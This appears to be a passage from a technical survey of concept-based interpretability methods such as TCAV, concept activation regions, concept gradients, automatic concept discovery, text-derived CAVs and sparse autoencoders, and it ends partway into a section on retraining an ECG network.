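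Suppose the four animals sit at the corners of a square, with tigers at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can recognise each animal, but no straight line separates the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows. If the striped examples are half tigers and half zebras, and the references are half lions and half cows, the difference between the two means is zero.

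In practice the halves are rarely exactly equal, and the CAV points towards whichever animal is more common. The mean of the striped examples is $(0.2, 0.2)$ with 60% tigers and $(-0.2, -0.2)$ with 40%, so the two CAVs point in opposite directions. Every concept sensitivity changes sign, and a TCAV score of 0.8 becomes 0.2, even though both analysts collected the same two kinds of striped animal.

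Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region (CAR). They drop the assumption that a plane separates the two sets and assume only smoothness, meaning that two nearby points in a crowded part of the activation space should either both show the concept or both lack it. They measure nearness with a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. The one they use most is

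$$\kappa(a, a') = e^{-\gamma^2 \|a - a'\|^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. The concept density at a point is its average kernel value with the concept examples minus its average with the references. In the square with $\gamma = 1$ and 60% tigers, the density is 0.58 at the tigers, 0.38 at the zebras and $-0.48$ at the lions and cows. With 40% tigers, the first two values swap and all the signs stay the same. A region therefore removes the variation that comes from the mix of clusters, as long as every cluster has enough examples.

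The region comes from a support vector machine that uses this kernel, which can bend its boundary around separate clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained it on 200 concept examples and 200 references. On handwritten digits, with concepts such as "loop", adding more examples did not improve its accuracy further. It was more accurate than a linear classifier on digits, heartbeat recordings and the CUB bird photographs. The gap was largest in the later layers, which tend to have fewer activations, making a linear boundary harder to find. The advantage also varies by network. For the bird concepts in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the kernel classifier averaged 89% and the linear one 87%, so most of these concepts were close to linearly separable there.

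A region has no single direction, so the TCAR score is instead the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared this score with the share of the class's pictures that people had labeled as showing the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits and 0.86 for birds, against 0.60 and 0.52 for TCAV. They also applied the method to film reviews and medical data.

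This comparison favours TCAR because a score does well on it by detecting the concept, and TCAV was not meant to estimate how many zebras have stripes. A network could represent stripes clearly but not use them to compute the zebra logit. The TCAR score would then be close to 1, but the TCAV score should not be. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat a high TCAV score for yellow wings in American crows as a false association, since crows don't have yellow wings. It may well be one, but a step towards yellow wings could in principle raise the crow logit, and human labels of crows cannot rule that out.

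They do describe a way to bring the gradient back, using the slope of the concept density at an input's activations. This slope points towards more of the concept, so it can serve as a CAV that differs from input to input. Its dot product with the gradient of the class's output is then a local concept sensitivity. This could work poorly for the inputs TCAV usually examines. Zebra photographs, for example, may already lie near the middle of a striped cluster, where the density is almost flat and the direction of its slope depends on small chance differences in the sampled examples.

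### Concept Gradient

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep TCAV's question and drop its linear assumption. They train a second network, $g$, to predict the concept, starting from a copy of the model and fine-tuning it on concept labels. For a single concept, the concept gradient of a class output $f$ is

$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}.$$

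Both gradients are taken with respect to the activations of one layer. The result estimates how much the class output changes per unit change in the concept.

With a single activation $a$, the formula is the chain rule. If the concept is $g = a^2$ and the class output is $f = 3a^2$, the output always rises by 3 when the concept rises by 1. A fixed CAV pointing in the positive direction gives a sensitivity of $6a$, which is positive for half of the inputs and negative for the other half. The concept gradient is $6a / 2a = 3$ for every input except $a = 0$, where it is undefined. The method removes the error from representing a nonlinear concept with a single fixed direction. If the concept is linear in the activations, the concept gradient has the same sign as the ordinary concept sensitivity, so the TCAV score does not change.

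Bai and colleagues first defined two concepts as sine functions of two inputs and trained a small network to predict a weighted sum of them, so they knew each concept's exact importance. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the concept gradient and 0.0347 for the best CAV. But both sine functions always increase over the range of inputs they chose. TCAV counts only signs, while this error also depends on magnitudes, so a method that got every sign right would still have a large error if its magnitudes were wrong.

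The second test used CUB, which has roughly 11,000 photographs and 112 bird attributes. The researchers ranked the attributes by importance for each photograph and checked what share of those labelled as present came in the top 30. For three networks, the share was about 98% with the concept gradient and between 61% and 73% with TCAV. As with TCAR, a high share shows that the method finds what is in the picture, but not that the network uses it. Another variant computed the importance of all 112 attributes jointly, a possible remedy for entanglement, and the share fell to 31%. When two concepts overlap heavily, the joint calculation can credit one with the whole effect and give the other a negative score.

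The method also has the same problem with distractors, because $g$ is a classifier. Many changes to the activations raise the output of $g$ by the same amount, and Bai and colleagues choose the smallest. In the brightness example, the smallest change lowers the second activation by 0.83 for every unit it adds to the first, although real stripes don't change the second activation. The concept gradient would therefore be negative for the same input that the linear classifier got wrong. Fine-tuning a network also takes far more labelled pictures than the 30 or 50 that many TCAV analysts collect.

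### What a better estimator cannot correct

Each of these methods uses only the activations and a label that marks which pictures show the concept. If every concept example is a striped animal and no reference picture contains an animal, the labels for "striped" and "animal" are identical, so every method returns the same answer for both. Distinguishing the two concepts requires other pictures, such as striped fabrics or plain-coloured animals.

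The pattern-CAV can pick up a feature that is only weakly correlated with the concept. The proof by Pahde and colleagues that noise drops out assumes that the noise is independent of the concept labels. Suppose that stripes raise the first activation by 1, with a variance of 0.25 within each set. The striped pictures also show more animals, which raises the second activation by 1 on average, with a variance of 4. If the two activations vary independently within each set, the pattern-CAV points along the difference of means, $(1, 1)$, so animals count as much as stripes. The best linear classifier is closer to the intended concept here, because it gives the noisier second activation only one-sixteenth the weight of the first.

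Neither estimator is safer in general. Classifier weights can be misleading when distractors are correlated with the activation that carries the concept, and the difference of means is misleading when a second feature is more common in one set. An analyst can compute both from the same activations with little extra computation. A large gap between their scores is a reason to look for one of these causes.

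A flexible boundary can make the result depend more on the examples. Suppose striped fabrics lie around $(3, 0)$, the references around $(0, 0)$ and zebras around $(3, 8)$. A linear classifier trained on the fabrics would put its boundary near 1.5 on the first activation, and the zebras would fall on the striped side. For a kernel classifier with $\gamma = 1$, the zebras are so far from every example that all the kernel values are practically zero. A constant in the classifier then determines the classification, which is the same for any picture far from the examples. The TCAR score, which is the share of zebra photographs inside the concept region, could be 0 with fabrics as the concept examples and close to 1 with striped animals.

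Testing on held-out pictures can reveal that a boundary is too flexible. When Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernels on the handwritten digits, the Matérn kernel fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse than their usual kernel on new ones. However, this test can't reveal a bias in the training examples if the held-out pictures come from the same source. The linear "horse" classifiers that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained without any horses show how well a classifier can do by using background and resemblance, and a curved boundary has more ways of using both.

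The main experiments for all three methods took their concept examples from one dataset at a time, so they don't show whether scores based on examples from two sources would agree better than they do under TCAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar came closest to testing this when they replaced the backgrounds of the bird photographs, but they did so only in the pictures being tested, not in the concept examples. The correlation between TCAR scores and human labels fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

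## The case for having algorithms supply the concepts

An analyst studying how an image classifier recognises basketball might collect pictures of balls, hoops and courts but never think of the players' jerseys. TCAV would then give no score for jerseys. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) objects that people can test only the concepts they think of and have to label examples of each one. The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds concepts in the pictures instead. For Inception V3's basketball class, the most important concept it found was the jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected.

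In other methods, the analyst names the concept and a second model supplies the direction or the examples. Either way, the analyst collects fewer pictures, but someone still has to determine what the resulting direction represents.

### Discovering concepts with ACE

The algorithm, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), starts from pictures of a single class. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on 100 ImageNet classes with 50 pictures each, in four steps:

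1. A segmentation algorithm cuts each picture into patches of similar pixels. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. Fifty pictures give 7,250 patches.
2. ACE resizes each patch to the classifier's input size, fills the empty area with grey and records the activations at a late layer.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the patches into 25 groups with similar activations. ACE keeps the 40 patches nearest the centre of each group and drops groups that are very small or come from only a few pictures.
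4. Each remaining cluster becomes a set of concept examples, and TCAV gives it a score.

The clusters have no names, so a person has to inspect them, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

People can easily see that the patches in a cluster belong together. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to pick the odd one out of six images, and the participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts that people had labelled. They agreed less about names. When they described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". An analyst who called that cluster "face" would draw a different conclusion about the network from a high score than one who called it "person". As in ordinary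 TCAV, the word may not match the examples, though with ACE the analyst chooses the word after the examples have been found instead of starting with it.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the high-scoring clusters affected the network's predictions. Removing a class's five most important concepts from correctly classified pictures made the network misclassify more than 80% of them. They then pasted patches from the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. Both tests change the picture, so they are better evidence than the plausibility of the scores. ACE gave a low score to the asphalt in pictures of police vans, so patches don't score high merely because they come from pictures of the class.

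Some of the clusters ACE found were near-duplicates, such as those for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, which all had similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these clusters differently or whether they should be merged. An analyst who merges them must decide how many patches of each kind to include, which brings back the problem of choosing concept examples by hand.

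ACE also finds only concepts that occupy a region of the class's own pictures, so it can't test every concept that TCAV can. For example, it could not test whether spots affect the zebra class, because zebra pictures rarely contain spots.

### Better segments and a measure of what is missing

ACE also resizes its patches and pads them with grey, which creates another problem. If the reference examples are ordinary photographs, a linear classifier can separate them from the patches by the grey alone. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) criticises ACE for adding this noise and for discarding clusters without measuring how much information is lost.

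HU-MCD gets its patches from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects in pictures. To hide the area around a segment, it passes a mask through the classifier along with the picture, rather than filling that area with grey. From the second layer on, the classifier then ignores activations that come only from the hidden area. HU-MCD then clusters the segments, setting the number of clusters to the average number of segments per picture, whereas ACE's choice of 25 was arbitrary.

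HU-MCD does not use TCAV scores. It represents each cluster by a subspace, which is a set of several directions, and splits the final layer's weight vector for a class into one part per concept:

$$w = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k + w_{\text{rest}}.$$

The last part is what the discovered concepts do not cover. If this remainder is large, the analyst knows that the list of concepts is incomplete, which TCAV scores cannot show. In the paper's illustrative example, the completeness is 0.66, where 1 would mean nothing is left over. Grobrügge and colleagues report that people found HU-MCD's concepts easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

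The analyst still has to name the clusters, and the concepts now also depend on SAM. SAM tends to follow object outlines, so it may not give a separate segment to a texture, such as stripes, that covers a whole object.

A second model can also help name the concepts. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) proposes a method that automatically suggests words for a CAV. The method gave meaningful descriptions for CAVs whose concepts were already known, but the paper leaves how well people understand the descriptions to later research.

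### Training a CAV from words

An analyst using a vision-language model such as CLIP can start with a phrase instead of a set of pictures. CLIP converts pictures and text into vectors, called embeddings, and the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and a phrase's embedding measures how well the two match. These embeddings can't be used directly as CAVs, because CLIP and the classifier under study have different activation spaces.

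Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, get around this by comparing how the two models respond to the same 1,000 pictures. For the phrase "a photo of a skyscraper", CLIP gives each picture $x$ a similarity $s(x)$. An algorithm then looks for a vector $v$ in the classifier's activation space that gives similar values, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x}\left(\cos(v, f_l(x)) - \tilde{s}(x)\right)^2.$$

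Here $\tilde{s}(x)$ is CLIP's similarity adjusted for scale. Suppose CLIP's similarities average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and typical similarities in the classifier average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A picture with a CLIP similarity of 0.24 is two standard deviations above average, so its target becomes 0.70.

Two further steps refine the method. The first averages the embeddings of several phrases, such as "a bright photo of [concept]" and "a cropped photo of [concept]". The second requires some labelled examples of the concept and gives more weight to pictures whose similarity to those examples is steady.

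In their main test, Huang and colleagues used ten labelled examples and ten references for each of 468 Broden concepts, so they did not train CAVs from words alone. The table shows the accuracy on the remaining pictures after each added step, for two of the nine classifiers.

| How they trained the CAV | ResNet-18 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 68.9% | 65.4% |
| With CLIP's similarities | 67.2% | 63.2% |
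| With the adjustment for scale | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| With several phrases | 76.4% | 69.4% |
| With weighted pictures | 77.5% | 70.5% |

Using CLIP's similarities made the CAVs slightly worse until Huang and colleagues adjusted the scale. The complete method then gained between 3 and 9 points across the classifiers. That gain is useful to an analyst who has only ten examples, but it does not show that words can replace a large set of good pictures.

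The effect on TCAV scores is harder to interpret. The average score in ResNet-18 rose from 76% to 96% for concept-class pairs that ought to be related, but Huang and colleagues chose those pairs by using a language model to compare the names of the concept and the class. A high score therefore shows that the CAV matches the association between the names. A correct CAV would lower this average if the classifier did not use a concept that people associate with the class.

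They did train CAVs from words alone for 40 ImageNet classes, using descriptions based on Wikipedia, such as "a round marine animal with a stocky tail". For each description, they treated the 50 test pictures that CLIP matched best as the correct answers and checked how many were among the CAV's top 100. Depending on the classifier, 73% to 86% were, compared with about 5% for a random vector. The CAVs had clearly learned to imitate CLIP, but because CLIP supplied both the training signal and the correct answers, the test could not detect concepts that CLIP represents badly.

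*TextCAVs* learns linear maps between CLIP's embeddings and the classifier's activations, as Nicolson (2024) explains in his Oxford thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*. The analyst types a word, and a map converts CLIP's embedding of it into a concept vector. Testing another concept takes almost no extra effort because the method doesn't train a separate vector for each one. In the ImageNet experiment in *TextCAVs* (2024), a language model wrote the list of concepts to test.

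The best evidence for this method comes from a competition with known answers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), entrants looked for trojans, faults deliberately planted in a network so that a particular feature triggers the wrong class. Nicolson ranked concepts by how much more strongly the faulty network responded to them than a normal one did. *TextCAVs* reports that he came third and identified all four secret trojans. He still had to remove concepts that seemed unrelated to a trojan, so the search relied on his judgement as well as the scores.

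Comparing two networks also made the task easier, because an error in CLIP's representation of a word affects both networks and partly cancels. An ordinary TCAV test has no second network to cancel the error. If CLIP's embedding of "nurse" is partly an embedding of "woman", the linear map carries the mixture into the CAV, which then has the same fault as the "boat" CAV that included water. But here the association came from CLIP, so the analyst could not find it by looking through concept examples.

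### Writing the concept examples with a language model

A generative model can also produce the concept examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on 500 concepts for two versions of the language model Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses to 72 instructions and worked the concept into each response. The same 72 ordinary responses by Gemma served as references for every concept. A full set of 144 examples cost less than one cent.

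A response is labeled as a concept example because GPT-4o-mini was prompted to include the concept. Verifying the labels for all 500 concepts would require someone to check 36,000 responses.

A more serious problem is that the two sets have different authors. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the concept examples and Gemma wrote all the references, so the difference of means contains the concept and also the difference between the two models' styles. This second part is the same for every concept. Suppose that the directions for two unrelated concepts have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the shared style part has length 0.5 and is at right angles to both. The cosine similarity of the two CAVs is then

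$$\frac{0.5^2}{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.2,$$

although the concepts have nothing in common. Subject matter can add to this, because Wu and colleagues matched the instructions for the concept examples to the concept's genre (text, code or mathematics), while the references covered all three.

The evaluation partly guards against this because it includes harder counterexamples, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that use a word related to the concept in another sense. For the concept "baseball", such a response might mention a bat, meaning the animal. A CAV that detected only GPT-4o-mini's style would wrongly classify these responses as examples of the concept. Wu and colleagues did not use such counterexamples in training, although doing so could have removed the style from the CAV.

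The results below are averages over two layers in each version of Gemma. The detection column gives each method's AUC on new responses. To measure steering, Wu and colleagues added the direction to Gemma's activations while it generated text. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

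| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.2 | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier | 94.0 | 0.10 |
| Word counts, no activations | 91.4 | not tested |
| Prompting, no direction | 92.9 | 0.89 |

In the third row, a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma, came within three points of the best CAVs. Wu and colleagues explain that the classifier exploits statistical biases in generated text. The detection figures therefore prove little, because high accuracy on generated examples may reflect the words GPT-4o-mini tends to use for a concept.

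The first two rows support the distinction that Pahde and colleagues drew for images. The classifier and the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference of means was more than twice as effective at changing what Gemma wrote, and prompting was far more effective than either.

Matched pairs would solve the problem of authorship. The same model would write each response twice, once with the concept and once without it, so that style, genre and topic largely cancel. Pairing also reduces noise. If each activation has variance $\sigma^2$ in both sets and the two halves of a pair have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference of means from $n$ pairs is

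$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, 50 matched pairs give a CAV as stable as one from 500 unmatched examples of each kind. An image generator could produce such pairs by drawing the same shirt with and without stripes. But it might also change the folds or the lighting, so someone would have to check the pairs for such changes.

These experiments don't show whether a different prompt or generator would have given the same direction. Wu and colleagues generated their data with one model and did not compare CAVs from differently worded prompts in their main results. Huang and colleagues compared vision-language models, and accuracy in ResNet-18 ranged from 76% with one version of CLIP to 80% with a later variant, EVA-CLIP. However, they did not report the angle between the resulting CAVs. Two CAVs can have similar accuracy and still point in different directions, as the ADE20k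 and Pascal CAVs did.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without any concept labels. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it from a short list of ingredients. The first half computes a strength for every direction in a large dictionary and sets the weak ones to zero. The second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

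$$\hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b.$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the directions, which researchers call features, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are their strengths, and $b$ is a constant vector. There are many more features than activations. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(\text{number of nonzero strengths}).$$

The first term is smaller when the copy is more accurate, and the second is smaller when the copy uses fewer features. Suppose that the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that $b$ is zero. The activation vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ can be written as 1.2 times the first feature plus 1.6 times the second, or as twice the third. Both copies are exact, but the loss is $\lambda$ lower for the copy that uses only the third feature. So if many texts produce activations along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the autoencoder tends to learn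 a separate feature for that direction.

An analyst could use a feature's direction $d_i$ as a CAV. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) recommends these directions over the weights used to compute the features' strengths, for the same reason that Pahde and colleagues prefer the pattern-CAV to classifier weights.

Training requires no concept examples, but the resulting features have no labels. AxBench took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public website, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini had written most of them. Wu and colleagues say such labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

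The labels had a large effect on detection. Sparse autoencoders scored only 69.5 with Neuronpedia's labels, but 91.7 when Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated their generated training examples. Evidently, many of the autoencoders had a feature that could detect the concept, but it was not the one labelled with it. However, choosing features this way requires the labelled examples that the autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary. It also did not improve steering, which scored 0.17 with the original labels and 0.16 with the newly chosen features.

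Jørgensen and Hansen label the features with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave their own posts. For each post, they compute the share of words or word fragments on which a feature is active, then look for a tag that matches the posts where this share is high. A good match needs precision, meaning the feature is rarely active in other posts, and recall, meaning it is active in most posts with the tag. A feature for sport in general would have high recall for "baseball" but low precision.

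With these labels, steering on AxBench came close to the results of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute and had averaged 0.62, though prompting still did better. The improvement suggests that poor labels explain much of the weak steering in the original benchmark. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of features and tags, after removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. An analyst who wants to test a particular concept can't choose from the best matches in this way, and the dictionary may not contain that concept.

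The name of a feature can also depend on the texts used to find it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier research in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one dataset to another, much as the neuron labels in the scene classifier did. They check labels by steering, which tests how a feature affects the output, something a match with tags alone cannot show. If a feature is correctly labelled "baseball", increasing its strength should make the model write about baseball, and a language model, GPT-4o, judges whether it does.

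## Measuring how much the concept examples matter

Concept examples may come from a person, a clustering algorithm or a language model, and a different source could have supplied different ones. If unstable scores are mostly sampling noise, two analysts who each collect enough striped pictures should reach the same conclusion about a network. But they may disagree however many pictures they collect if the choice of examples determines what TCAV measures. An analyst can find out which is true for a given network and concept, but not with the usual significance test, because it keeps the concept examples fixed.

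### Changing one thing at a time

A better test starts from one network, one layer, one way of computing the CAV and one set of test inputs. The analyst then makes each of the following changes on its own, several times.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| New references from the same pool | Concept examples and network | Noise from drawing references |
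| New concept examples from the same pool | References and network | Noise from drawing concept examples |
| Concept examples from another source, such as striped animals instead of fabrics | References and network | Effect of the source, plus noise from drawing the examples |
| Another kind of reference, such as plain fabrics instead of random pictures | Concept examples and network | Effect of the contrast |
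| A retrained network | All the pictures | Whether the result holds beyond one network |

Switching the concept images from fabrics to animals matters only if it changes the TCAV result more than switching from one set of fabrics to another. The sets should be the same size and contain a similar mix of classes. Pfau and colleagues require the same number of concept images from each class, because otherwise a new source could also bring in new classes.

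Changing one thing at a time can miss combined effects. Concept examples from fabrics and from animals might give the same score against random pictures but different scores against plain-coloured animals. An analyst who suspects this can test each source of examples against each kind of reference picture.

### What to compare

The cosine similarity of two CAVs shows whether they point the same way, but it needs a baseline. Suppose the "concept examples" are really random pictures, and an analyst computes two CAVs by the difference of means, with the same concept examples and equally large new sets of references. Both CAVs contain the same chance deviation of the concept mean, and each adds an unrelated deviation of about the same size from its references. Their cosine similarity is then about

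$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5,$$

although the examples have nothing in common. The same happens if the references stay fixed and the concept examples change. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a stable concept if the CAVs share half of their pictures.

Low similarity between CAVs can also mislead, because a method that produces less similar CAVs may be about as accurate and lead to similar conclusions. *FastCAV* (2025) computed 30 CAVs for each Broden concept, using the same 60 concept pictures and 60 new random ones each time. With a version of the difference of means, the average similarity ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 across eight networks, while with support vector machines it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 across the seven networks where the computation finished. Yet the accuracies of the two methods differed by at most three points. In a test of the class "ladybug",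 "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged" with both methods.

Cosine similarity is no help with retrained networks, because the same position in the activation vector can represent different things in each network.

*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the average similarity between CAVs by how well they separate the concept from other concepts. This penalises CAVs that always point the same way but can't detect the concept. But a low product may not show which of the two scores is low, so it is safer to report both. For example, a separation of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.3 give 0.27, while a separation of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 give 0.45, so the CAVs that detect the concept better get the lower result.

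The change in the TCAV score is closer to what the analyst wants to know. But two CAVs can both produce a score of 0.6 while giving sensitivities of opposite sign for up to 80% of the inputs. Counting the inputs whose sensitivity changes sign reveals this, although the count includes inputs whose sensitivity only moved from just above zero to just below it. The analyst should compare this count with the number of sign changes that result from replacing only the references.

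If the whole score moved from above the random average to below it, the analyst's conclusion would change. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 may be noise, so only reversals between two statistically significant results should count.

Comparing rankings of concepts can exaggerate small changes in scores and miss large ones. If three concepts score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 with one source of examples and 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90 with another, the ranking reverses although no score moved by more than 0.04. If the scores fall from 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25, the ranking stays the same although two concepts now appear to lower the logit.

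### Splitting the variance

This example uses invented scores. Four analysts each collect 50 striped pictures from a different source and test the same network on the same zebra photographs. Each analyst runs TCAV five times, with new random references each time.

| Source of the concept examples | Scores of the five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrics | 0.70, 0.74, 0.66, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.70 |
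| Animals | 0.60, 0.56, 0.62, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Road signs | 0.48, 0.52, 0.46, 0.44, 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Flags | 0.66, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.62 |

The variance within each row is 0.001, which is the noise from the references. The four averages have a mean of 0.60 and a variance of

$$\frac{0.10^2 + 0^2 + (-0.12)^2 + 0.02^2}{3} \approx 0.00827.$$

Some of this is still noise from the references, because each average covers only five runs. Subtracting $0.001/5 = 0.0002$ leaves about 0.00807 as the variance between concept sets. The concept sets' share of the variance in a single run's score is

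$$\frac{0.00807}{0.00807 + 0.001} \approx 0.89.$$

More runs would barely help these analysts agree. The standard deviation of their averages is about 0.091 with five runs each, and would still be 0.090 with 500. Averaging over four concept sets would halve the standard deviation.

We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how often two analysts with different sources would reach different conclusions. If the averages for different sources follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.09, about 13% of them fall below 0.5. The two analysts' averages would then fall on opposite sides of 0.5 in about $2 \times 0.13 \times 0.87 \approx 23\%$ of cases.

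Each source supplied only one set, so the variance between sets combines the effect of the source with chance differences in which 50 pictures were drawn. The analysts would need at least two sets from each source to separate these effects. Four sets also give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation of the averages, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.34. With ten sets and the same estimate, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.17.

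### How many concept examples are enough

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the effect of drawing new concept examples from the same pool. They drew sets of different sizes and recomputed the CAV each time, using images, census data, film reviews and CLIP. Larger sets generally made the CAVs and concept sensitivities more stable, but the stability of TCAV scores again improved less predictably. They present these results as curves and do not say how large a set is sufficient. They also warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

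*Visual-TCAV* (2024), an extension of TCAV that also shows where in a picture the network finds a concept, suggests using 30 to 50 pictures for each concept. The researchers started with 120 pictures for "striped" and 75 for "steeple", then drew smaller subsets 50 times. With 30 pictures, the average error in the concept's estimated contribution to the output was below 0.01. Even five pictures gave a rough estimate. The researchers tested only these two concepts, at one layer of one network, and did not measure TCAV scores.

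This test makes small sets look more reliable than they are, because every picture in a subset also belongs to the full set. If the activations have total variance $V$, the expected squared distance between the mean of 30 steeples and the mean of the full 75 is

$$V\left(\frac{1}{30} - \frac{1}{75}\right) = 0.02\,V.$$

For two analysts who each collect 30 different steeples from the same large source, it is $2V/30 \approx 0.067\,V$, more than three times as much.

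Other recommendations are based on different criteria. *FastCAV* advises at least 60 examples per concept, because CAV accuracy stayed high above that number in three networks. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) compared 10, 20 and 50 examples and found average importance scores of 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115, with no clear trend. The researchers chose a minimum of 20 because it let them test 63 concepts, compared with 43 at a minimum of 50.

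No single number can suit every concept, because weak effects need more examples. Suppose an analyst uses the difference of means and has unlimited references. A new concept set from the same source gives the right sign for an input at least 95% of the time if

$$n \geq \left(\frac{1.645\,s_C}{S}\right)^2,$$

where $S$ is the input's true concept sensitivity and $s_C$ is the standard deviation of the dot products between its gradient and the concept examples' activations. With $S = 0.20$ and $s_C = 1.0$, as in the earlier zebra example, this takes 68 striped pictures. An effect half as strong takes 271.

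### Mislabelled concept examples

Some of the examples may not show the concept at all. *Visual-TCAV* tested this by adding random pictures to the concept examples. The results changed little, even when random pictures made up half of the set.

The difference of means explains why. If a share $q$ of the concept examples are random pictures from the same source as the references, the expected CAV is

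$$(1-q)\,(\mu_C - \mu_R).$$

Mixing random pictures into the concept set makes the CAV shorter but doesn't change its direction on average, so the signs of the directional derivatives also stay the same on average. However, the direction becomes noisier. If the two kinds of picture vary equally, a set of 30 good and 30 random pictures adds as much noise to the direction as 15 good pictures alone.

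Errors in real labels can follow a pattern. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared two kinds of label for the CUB bird photographs. Class-level labels assign the same attributes to every bird of a species, and image-level labels describe each photograph. The two kinds agreed only about 82–84% of the time, and removing uncertain labels barely raised agreement. Agreement was lower for attributes that are hard to see, such as details of the tail, than for overall colour or size.

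Some mismatches occurred because the species had an attribute that the photograph did not show. An analyst who used class-level labels for "long tail" would therefore include photographs of birds whose tails are hidden but whose species is recognisable. These examples would shift the CAV towards representing those species.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels on networks that predict concepts and then use them to predict the class. With 30% noise, accuracy fell by 51% on CUB but by only 9.4% on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. These figures don't carry over to TCAV, because concept bottleneck networks learn from the concept labels and networks tested with TCAV don't. But they suggest that an error rate that is tolerable in one dataset may be harmful in another.

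### Testing the same concept on other photographs

A TCAV score also depends on the inputs the analyst tests. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues changed these inputs but took all their concept examples from one dataset. They trained 16 network designs on each of three collections of skin-lesion photographs, which gave them 48 networks. For each network, they trained 20 CAVs for each of eight features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. They then computed TCAV scores on photographs from all three collections.

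They replaced each score that should be low with 1 minus the score, then averaged the scores separately for benign and malignant features. These averages changed little from one collection to another. Across networks, the median largest gap was between 0.013 and 0.030, depending on the training collection and the group of scores. The largest gap for any network was 0.238.

The study supports using the same CAVs on photographs from another hospital, but it does not test whether a different set of concept examples would give the same scores. The averages can also hide reversals. If one feature's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the average stays at 0.5.

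The choice of layer may explain part of the stability. Schwinghammer and colleagues took the activations just after the last convolutional layer. Because few layers remain between that point and the output, gradients may differ little between photographs, in which case replacing the photographs would have little effect on the scores.

### Retraining the network

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (2026), Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues made several of the design's changes on a single task. They trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long recordings. Their three concepts were uneven spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at three depths in the network, which gave nine results.

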